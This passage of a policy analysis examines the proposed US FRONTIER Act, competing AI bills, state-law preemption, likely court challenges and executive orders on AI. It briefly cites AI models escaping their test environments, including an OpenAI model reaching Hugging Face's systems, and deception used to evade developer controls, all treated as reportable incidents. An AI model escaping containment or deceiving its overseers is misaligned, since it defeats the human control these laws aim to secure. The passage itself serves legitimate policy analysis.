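"Critical safety incident", the term that triggers reporting, is broader. It includes unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), including theft, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Only the item on harm requires that damage has occurred. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Exempting such tests is sensible because developers might otherwise run fewer of them.

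The bill does not define "loss of control". The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems in July seems a clear case, but it is less clear whether a developer must report a model that leaves its test environment for ten minutes while engineers watch. A definition would fit well in Representative Subramanyam's proposed language on containment, which Kelley linked to the Hugging Face incident.

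Under the bill's unusual safety standard, a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would reject that gamble, particularly if the benefits went to customers and shareholders while everyone bore the risk. The bill also includes no method for valuing deaths.

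### What each tier must do

A company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model it releases; report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours; alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
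| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, normally every three months; register, disclose major owners and pay a fee |
| Very large | Retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which assesses the company continuously and reports at least every six months |

The 72 hours begin when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if its investigation is unfinished.

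The lowest tier's duties are lighter than they look. A release report must describe assessments of catastrophic risk only if the developer made them under its safety framework, and developers in this tier do not need a framework. Alder's report could therefore list a release date, supported languages and intended uses, and contain nothing about catastrophic risk. If Alder used its model only internally, it would not have to publish a report.

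In the large tier, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. In the top tier, a verification organization also judges whether the framework is good enough. King compares the first check to confirming that a student answered the essay question, and the second to judging whether the argument holds up. Birch and Cedar would get only the first check, though their frameworks would still have to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

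King considers the licensed verifiers the bill's greatest strength because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. King expects competition to reward rigor and speed, since no developer wants an incompetent verifier.

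But each developer chooses and pays its own verifier, so verifiers could also compete by being lenient. To guard against this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules and to revoke a verifier's license if the models it verified turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

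Other provisions weaken the verifiers' incentives. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine. Losing the license would be the main punishment, although lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

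### Who runs it, and with what money

One line in the FRONTIER Act's definitions section creates the Under Secretary's post. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that official would have to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license and supervise verifiers, review incident reports, run the register and advise on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. According to the essay, the President appoints and the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries.

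The bill gives the new official 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, on frameworks, verifiers and what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. While still hiring staff, the office would have to publish a proposal for each set, collect public comments and respond to them.

Delay in licensing verifiers would postpone the bill's most demanding duty. A very large developer must have a verifier within one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on the work, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed none. If that license came on day 180, Dogwood would not need a verifier until about day 545, and the first assessment could arrive six months later, about two years after the bill became law.

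The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the office it put in charge, and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill has neither provision. An authorization gives the appropriations committees a number to start from, though Congress must still appropriate the funds and could fund the Under Secretary's office without one. The bill's registration fees would not replace the $100 million. They may cover only the cost of running the register, and they would normally go to the Treasury because the text does not say that the office may keep them.

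The Under Secretary's lack of subpoena power would matter because incident reports may contain little detail. Unless later regulations require more, they need to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Suppose Alder reports that a model escaped its test environment but leaves out what the model did next. The Under Secretary could ask, but Alder could decline to answer. The Attorney General could sue and obtain documents through the lawsuit, but would first need grounds to think Alder had broken the law. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records and witnesses.

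The bill gives the Under Secretary more power over the top tier. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment of Dogwood after an incident, and may see the verifier's unredacted report and the materials behind it. Extending those powers to every frontier developer that reports an incident would close most of the gap without giving the office a general subpoena power, which the industry would probably fight harder.

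Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, so an incident report filed 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. The fine for failing to register is fixed at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. That is less than half a percent of the $1 billion that any large developer has already spent, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

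### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even one that the company uses only internally. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and can come without warning if there is no time to give it. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings.

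Suppose the Secretary serves Dogwood with a provisional order on day 0. Dogwood has until day 10 to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If Dogwood requests one on day 10, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide. The provisional order expires on day 45, and a final order is valid only if the Secretary issues it before then, so the Secretary may have as little as five days after the decision to issue it. Dogwood cannot challenge the order in court until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. It could therefore lose the use of its best model for six weeks without a judge reviewing the evidence.

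The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison. An order covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without that provision, a company could copy a suspended model's abilities into a new model.

The power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm, so a present one is a risk that exists now, even if the harm is years away. The sponsors probably meant that the harm itself must be close, and if so, they should put that in the definition.

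The definition also affects what the rest of the government can do, because Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised orders by several agencies, but if the Secretary of Commerce hesitates, nobody else in the executive branch can act on that ground. Only a top-tier developer's verifier has a duty to refer such a danger to the Secretary, so no one would have to alert the Secretary about Alder.

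### Errors in the text

The bill's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing threshold "set forth in subsection (l)", but Section 2 has no subsection (l). Its definitions are numbered from 1 to 22. The reference appears to mean definition 12, "frontier model", because *l* is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. Two other incorrect references follow the same pattern, with (o) matching definition 15, the large developer, and (v) matching definition 22, the very large developer. An earlier version probably used letters, and nobody updated the references.

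This reference determines whom the whole law covers, so a company facing a $30 million fine has a strong reason to litigate it, even though a court would almost certainly work out what Congress meant. Counsel can correct the reference in minutes before markup.

The drafters need to resolve a conflict in section 4 over audit reports. One part requires a large developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of its audit. Another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit. Companies will prefer to send the redacted copy, while the Under Secretary will want the unredacted one.

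### Three other designs

Three other bills answer the same questions differently.

| Bill | Systems covered | Main requirement | Federal office |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | Transparency for all; audits and verification for bigger companies | New Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025) | Models above a computing threshold | Federal testing | Department of Energy |
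| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney, 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or built for certain sensitive fields | Evaluation and possible federal review before release | New office in Commerce |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar, 2026) | Systems that match or exceed human abilities across many tasks | Permanent ban; pause on other advanced development | New cabinet department |

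The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the government in charge of testing. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), the Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a program to test the most powerful systems for dangerous behavior, and companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would make $1 million a day the maximum penalty.

The main advantage of this design is an independent examiner, which the developer neither chooses nor pays. The Energy Department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has staff who can test AI systems for weapons knowledge in secret. But 90 days is very little time to build such a program, and delays at one agency could hold up the whole industry. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued soon after the bill was introduced that two new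 Hawley bills "would set American AI and the economy back".

The Romney bill would require developers to evaluate a model before release, using a test designed by the government, and send in the results. The new office could then review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A developer whose release was prohibited could request a second 90-day review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days. Together, the three stages could take about nine months, a long time in an industry where companies release new models every few months.

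Review before release makes the most sense for open models, because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. The bill also covers more of the supply chain than the FRONTIER Act, because it would require sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to identify their foreign customers. It has no revenue tiers, so Alder would face the same review as Dogwood.

The Romney bill covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", which seems to exclude a model that a company keeps for its own use. It also bars the office from requiring tests for any risk outside the five it names. The office could test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but not whether it tries to escape its developer's control, which would be a serious omission after the incidents of 2026.

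The Sanders–Casar bill would ban artificial superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

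The argument for a ban is that no audit helps once a system is beyond anyone's control. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Sanders warning that an AI smarter than people "could act independently of human control", and reports that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill. The bill's definition also avoids the main weakness of computing thresholds, because it depends on what a system can do.

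A definition based on human performance is much harder to apply, however. A developer can count operations before it starts training, but it may not know whether a system matches human performance until the system exists, and by then the developer may have committed a crime. The term "broad range" also has no numerical threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. This objection is strong because current models outperform most people on a wide range of tests.

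Some critics of the bill still want strong regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supported an AI agency and thought a pause of several years might be necessary, but objected that the ban would be permanent and that the United States would impose it alone. The sponsors' summary commits the country to seeking international agreements, but the ban would not depend on them.

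## Writing provisions on state law and preparing for court challenges

California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier developers before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace those laws, add to them or leave them alone. If it displaces them, a few words in the bill determine how many other state laws it also displaces.

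### Three phrases and two state laws

A preemption clause names a subject, such as the development of AI models, and uses a connecting phrase to set how closely a state law must be tied to that subject to be preempted. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) compares three such phrases in its analysis of the June draft. The broadest, "relating to", preempts any state law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. The narrowest, "expressly regulates", comes from the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email, and preempts a state law only if the law's own text regulates the subject.

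The June draft used "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute contains, so judges would have no direct precedent for interpreting it. Bullock expected them to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law bars states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouse operations, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. (Bullock describes the pigs as inhumanely raised, but the case was not about how they were raised.) California argued that it was regulating sales. The Court rejected this argument because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and because any state could otherwise avoid the federal bar by writing its slaughterhouse requirements as bans on meat sales.

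The comparison is imperfect because the meat law's preemption clause is broader than the June draft's, and the draft exempted laws on what happens after a company deploys a model. It is still safer for a drafter to assume Bullock's reading, since companies would certainly argue for it.

Almost any of these phrases would cover California's SB 53, which explicitly regulates how frontier developers assess and manage their models' risks. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is harder to classify because it regulates the companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains the model in order to comply. If a law of this kind bars sexual conversations with children, and a filter on the finished chatbot is enough to comply, the law regulates deployment. If only retraining works, the law arguably regulates development, which the June draft defined to include fine-tuning.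 Whether the law survives could then depend on whether filters work well enough, which changes from year to year.

| Wording | California's SB 53 | Idaho's chatbot law |
|---|---|---|
| "Relating to" AI development | Falls | Probably falls |
| "Specifically regulating" AI development (June draft) | Falls for three years | Uncertain |
| "Expressly regulates" AI development | Probably falls | Survives |
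| "New substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (July bill) | Mostly falls | Survives |
| Floor on the same subjects (November summary) | Survives where it is more protective | Survives |

The reach of a preemption clause depends as much on the subject it covers as on the phrase that links state laws to that subject. A summary from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn describes preemption of state laws "related to" the regulation of frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. The phrase is broad, but the subject is narrow enough that the clause would probably spare Idaho's law. The June draft used a narrow phrase with a broad subject.

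### From a ceiling to a floor

The June draft set a ceiling on all state regulation of AI model development, though the ceiling would expire after three years and did not apply to generally applicable laws or to deployment. Trahan's office acknowledged in a document that the draft would displace AB 2013, a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data. The same document described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized", though Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Bullock thought the draft would also displace parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and the sponsors were unlikely to want a vote on displacing that ban.

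A sunset limits the damage if Congress gets the federal rules wrong. But for a bill enacted in 2026, three years would have run through most of 2029, and Bullock worried more about the laws states would pass in those years than about existing ones.

The July bill has no sunset, but it comes close to one-for-one replacement, in which federal law displaces a state duty only where it imposes its own. It displaces state law on three named subjects and exempts laws protecting minors, laws on deployers and users, state procurement rules and generally applicable laws. AB 2013 would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they govern how a company treats its employees, not what it discloses. Even so, section 9 of the bill text that Trahan's office posted does not quite match the federal duties, for three reasons.

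One is timing, because Section 9 has no delayed start. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework would lapse on the day the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish the federal version. Another is scope, because the clause on incident reporting covers incidents involving any "AI model", while the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. A state could not require the maker of a specialized biology model to report the model's theft, and the federal government would not. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its heading includes the words "Frontier AI".

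The third problem is that the word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states adopt after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 survives, or obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could keep a law that merely copies them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, but judges give a sponsor's summary much less weight than the text. The sponsors could resolve this by naming the three laws in the bill.

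In November Trahan proposed to turn this clause into a floor. The bill would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). "More protective" is hard to define. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but caps fines at $10,000, while federal law allows 72 hours and imposes fines of up to $1 million a day. A court that compares the laws as a whole might find the state law weaker and hold it preempted, while a court that compares them provision by provision would keep the 24-hour deadline.

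Drafters can copy the federal health-privacy rules, which let "more stringent" state laws stand and list what makes a law more stringent, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. An AI bill could list shorter deadlines, wider coverage and higher penalties, and could require courts to compare state and federal law one provision at a time.

A floor also needs protection from implied preemption, the doctrine that a state law is invalid if it conflicts with federal law or obstructs its purpose, even if Congress never mentioned state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent of such a conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy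 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A general clause preserving state law may not be enough. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit over a car without an airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal safety standard, even though the statute had a clause preserving such suits. A sponsor who wants a floor should state in the act that stricter state duties do not conflict with its purposes.

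### One national standard or many

A developer trains one model and releases it across the country, so it can't easily follow one set of development rules in California and another in Illinois. In practice it follows the strictest rules, and the legislators who wrote those rules make policy for millions of people who never elected them. The number of proposals is also a burden. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. A small company cannot follow them all, and a large one can do so only by hiring lawyers instead of engineers.

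National rules also protect people in states that have none. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan presented the June draft as a way to "elevate" leading state laws to nationwide standards.

Bullock argues for federal oversight because Washington has far more technical staff and money than any state, and only the federal government can realistically run high-stakes national security projects. Illinois's law requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, and the audited companies pay the auditors. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a bare-bones framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both the audits and the frameworks.

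One argument for state authority is that three states have enacted frontier laws while Congress has enacted none. The sponsors of the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions from SB 53 almost word for word, and without state laws they would have had less to copy and less pressure to act. States can also respond faster when something goes wrong. AI is changing so quickly that rules written in 2026 may be inadequate by 2028, and under a federal ceiling everyone would have to wait for Congress, which might not act. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.

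Federal rules also depend on the officials who enforce them. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Under a ceiling, a state whose residents disagree with the Secretary cannot write stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act softens this limit by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law, but they could enforce only federal requirements.

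Much of the case for federal legislation supports creating federal duties but doesn't justify a ceiling on what states can require. The Commerce Department could hire experts, license auditors and set minimum standards while California's SB 53 stayed in force. Justifying a ceiling also requires showing that complying with both federal and state rules is too costly, and for frontier safety that argument is weak at present. Bullock describes the three states' transparency provisions as substantially identical. Some details differ, such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a company can meet both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The argument would be much stronger if twenty states created incompatible audit systems.

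CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for assessing a clause aimed at three of them.

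Congress may also be unable to pass any bill without a ceiling. Andy Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan did so in exchange for the federal duties. A floor gives industry much less. The July bill still had a ceiling, yet CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising it. One-for-one replacement that takes effect only when the federal duties do, and expires unless Congress renews it, would meet most of the serious objections on both sides. It would not satisfy groups that want states to stay ahead of Washington.

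### Surviving in court

Companies that lose in Congress can sue, and the FRONTIER Act gives them several possible grounds.

The bill's central duties require companies to publish documents, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has fairly wide room to require businesses to disclose undisputed facts about their own services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply that lenient standard to notices that California required pregnancy centers to post about services they did not provide, including abortion.

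Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are closer to the FRONTIER Act. One concerned a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and the other concerned a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children. The court ruled against both because they forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. It ruled against the assessments of harm to children even though they went to state officials rather than the public.

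A duty to report the theft of a model's weights is legally safer than a duty to publish the thresholds at which a company considers a model catastrophically dangerous, because publishing thresholds is closer to a compelled opinion. The government would have a better case than California did, since preventing mass casualties is a very strong interest and the companies already publish similar documents voluntarily. Sponsors can improve the odds in court by asking for test results and procedures instead of judgments. The July bill lacks formal findings, so they could also add some that explain why Congress needs the information and cite actual incidents.

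**Delegation and agency interpretation.** Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court kept that lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a telephone subsidy program. The Court also let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company to help run the program, because the commission stayed in charge. That reasoning helps the case for the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers, because they can recommend changes to a developer, but the government licenses them and only the government can seek penalties.

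Vague wording is a bigger risk. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide the best reading of an ambiguous law themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable one, though they still respect a clear grant of authority to define a term. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so a court would probably accept reasonable criteria. The Act includes no similar instruction for "loss of control", so a developer could ignore the Under Secretary's guidance on that term and ask a judge for a narrower meaning. Adding the words "as the Under Secretary defines by regulation" would fix most of this problem.

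**Control over officials.** Some advocates want an AI regulator whose officials the president cannot fire for political reasons. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Sponsors now have to limit presidential control in other ways, such as fixed deadlines, reports to Congress or enforcement by state attorneys general.

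The Under Secretary has no protection from removal, so the FRONTIER Act avoids that problem. Its appointment process is more open to attack. The Constitution allows a department head to appoint only "inferior" officers, meaning those whom a superior supervises, and the Under Secretary would write binding national rules. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court treated members of a health panel as inferior officers because the Health Secretary could remove them at will and review their decisions. The FRONTIER Act doesn't state that the Commerce Secretary can review the Under Secretary's rules, but one added sentence could do so.

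**Emergency orders.** In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock criticized the action for its uncertain legal basis and lack of due process. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be better for both sides because it would give the Secretary explicit authority and the developer a hearing.

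The government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials shut down dangerous mines first and hear from the owners soon afterward. But the owners could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary 30 days from the developer's request, and the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary chose.

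Court review is the weaker point. Since most challenges must wait for a final order, the Secretary could let a provisional order expire after 45 days without any court ruling on whether the evidence justified the shutdown. The exception for constitutional claims is also narrow. It covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution, but does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish one company for its political speech. Letting the developer ask a federal court for temporary relief after ten days would do little to hinder the government in a real emergency, because a judge shown credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe is unlikely to lift the order.

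Fines raise fewer problems because the FRONTIER Act already requires the government to go to court to collect a penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks fines for fraud.

### When the duties fall and preemption survives

A court that finds part of a law unconstitutional normally strikes that part and leaves the rest, unless it is clear that Congress would not have wanted the rest without it. The July bill has no severability clause to guide that decision. Suppose the bill becomes law and SB 53's framework requirement lapses, and a court later throws out the federal framework rules because Congress gave the Under Secretary's powers to an improperly appointed official. Section 9 would still bar states from imposing duties on the same subject, so developers would face weaker oversight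 than they did before Congress acted.

An ordinary severability clause would make this worse, because it normally keeps the rest of the law in force, including section 9. The bill needs a linkage clause that ties preemption to the duties. It could read: "Section 9(b) shall not apply to a Covered Subject Area during any period in which a court has invalidated or enjoined a duty under this Act in that area." The clause covers injunctions because a preliminary injunction can last for years while a case continues. It should also provide that existing state laws become enforceable again, so that legislatures don't have to pass them a second time.

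Linkage would help least after a First Amendment ruling, because that amendment also binds the states. If the federal framework requirement is unconstitutional compelled speech, California's probably is too, though a state could try again with a narrower law. The most useful case for linkage would be if a court struck down the federal duties for a reason that applies only to the federal government, such as an improper appointment or an excessive delegation.

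States might have another defense under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can preempt state law only by regulating private parties, not by telling states what to enact. Without the federal duties, section 9 could look like an order to states. But in the same opinion, the Court approved of an airline law with similar wording because that law gave airlines a right to be free of state rules. AI developers would claim the same right.

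## Drafting an executive order and getting it signed

A president can issue an executive order on AI within weeks, without a vote in Congress. This makes an order attractive to people who have allies in the White House but can't get 60 votes in the Senate. However, an order doesn't add to the president's powers or budget, and the next president can revoke it.

A statute takes longer than an executive order, but it can impose new duties on companies, create penalties and authorize spending, and it stays in force until Congress changes it. A voluntary agreement can be even quicker than an order because it needs no legal basis, but a company that breaks it may face no penalty.

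The best choice depends mostly on what the proposal requires. Suppose a group wants CAISI to test models before release. If developers are willing, CAISI needs neither a statute nor an order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had announced such testing agreements by May 2026. If the group also wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to help, an order can direct it to. Fining a developer that refuses the tests would require a statute.

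### From draft to signature

An order needs a White House office to take charge of the draft. Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, oversaw Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, helped write it. The lead office sends drafts to the agencies that would carry out the order. Agencies often object to deadlines they can't meet, or to paragraphs that give their work to another department. An influential cabinet member can also shape the text. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which is unusual work for a finance ministry. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest this may be because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a large role in White House AI policy.

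Executive Order 11030, which President Kennedy signed in 1962, sets out the formal steps for issuing an order. The draft first goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with a letter explaining its purpose and its relation to existing law. OMB also analyzes the order's effect on the budget, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. If OMB approves, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviews the draft for "form and legality". The Office of the Federal Register then checks it for clerical errors before it goes to the president. If OMB or the Justice Department objects, the White House can still send the president the draft but must attach the reasons for the objection. Because these rules come from an executive order, a president who is short of time can depart from them.

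The lawyers who review an order mainly check whether the president may give the instruction, so their approval doesn't settle whether the resulting policy would be legal. Many instructions are also cautious. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, for example, directs the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a national disclosure standard. That instruction is easy to approve because the commission would have to justify the standard later.

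The government publishes signed orders in the Federal Register, usually within days. Trump signed the AI security order on a Tuesday, and it appeared that Friday. Agency deadlines normally run from the signing date. But both Trump orders end with a paragraph stating that they create no right enforceable in court against the government, so an advocacy group can't use either one to sue an agency that misses a deadline. Both also depend on "the availability of appropriations", so an agency without the money can cite that as an excuse for not acting.

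### How outsiders get their ideas in

Outsiders have the best chance of shaping an order before a full draft exists. Tom Kalil, who worked on technology policy in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, has long tested ideas with a thought experiment in which the president offers to call anyone in the world on your behalf. You have to say whom the president should call and what to ask them to do. Many AI proposals fail this test because they describe a goal without identifying an official who could pursue it.

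A proposal that passes can often fit in one sentence of draft text. For example, a drafter might write, "Within 120 days, the National Institute of Standards and Technology shall publish a form on which AI developers may report safety incidents." The institute already publishes voluntary guidance, so this would require no new authority and little money. If the drafter changed "may" to "must", the White House lawyers would ask which statute lets the institute require reports.

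Agencies and White House offices sometimes ask outside experts for such text. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft Order 14110, including its reporting requirements for AI developers. Publishing a proposal can also help. In the online publication Lawfare, Frazier and Dean Ball called for a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model before its release, and the 2026 security order later included something similar. The comparison is Frazier's own, and the similarity doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed the idea.

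Anyone can respond to a formal request for information, so it is hard to stand out. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in February 2025, it received more than 10,000. Taking a job there was far more effective for Ball, until then an outside commentator, than sending in a comment. He joined the White House staff that April and became one of the plan's main authors. Trump signed three related orders on the day the plan came out.

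### Biden's Order 14110

In *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's order to seize steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. Drafters who want an order to affect private companies therefore have to find a statute that already gives the president or an agency the necessary power.

Biden's drafters based the reporting requirements in Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government obtain supplies for national defense and lets it collect information from industry. The order required developers who trained models above a computing threshold to report to the Commerce Department, describing how they protected the models' weights and providing the results of their safety tests.

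Republican critics argued that Congress had written the law for defense production, not for general oversight of civilian software. Supporters could answer that a model able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons matters to national defense. Their case was reasonable, but only because the order required so little. It didn't require companies to run the tests, and it gave the department no way to block a model's release, even if a report showed that the model was dangerous.

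Most of the order's other instructions concerned the government's own work. In October 2024 the White House reported that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on time, more than 100 in total. This was the White House's own assessment, but agencies did publish a great deal, including guidance on the risks of generative AI and rules for the government's use of AI. The order had created a White House council under the deputy chief of staff to coordinate the work, which probably helped.

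The reporting duty moved more slowly. The Commerce Department did not propose a rule requiring regular reports until September 2024, and never finalized it.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and three days later ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. The reporting requirement ended, but some of the work survived where another law or institution supported it. Statutes from 2020 and 2022 already required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use AI, so the new administration replaced Biden's guidance instead of dropping it, and the replacement kept agencies' chief AI officers. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up alongside the order, became CAISI.

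### Trump's order against state AI laws

Five months after the Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to achieve part of the same result with existing powers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses three main tools.

The first is litigation. The order directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. LawAI notes that the task force may use any legal argument the Justice Department can find. This part of the order has the firmest legal basis because the department can already sue states, but judges will decide whether its challenges succeed.

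The second is money. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and make states with those laws ineligible for certain leftover broadband funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That qualification matters because the government would need to show that the broadband statute allows it to cut off the money. In a similar dispute in 2018, a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities, because Congress had not authorized the condition.

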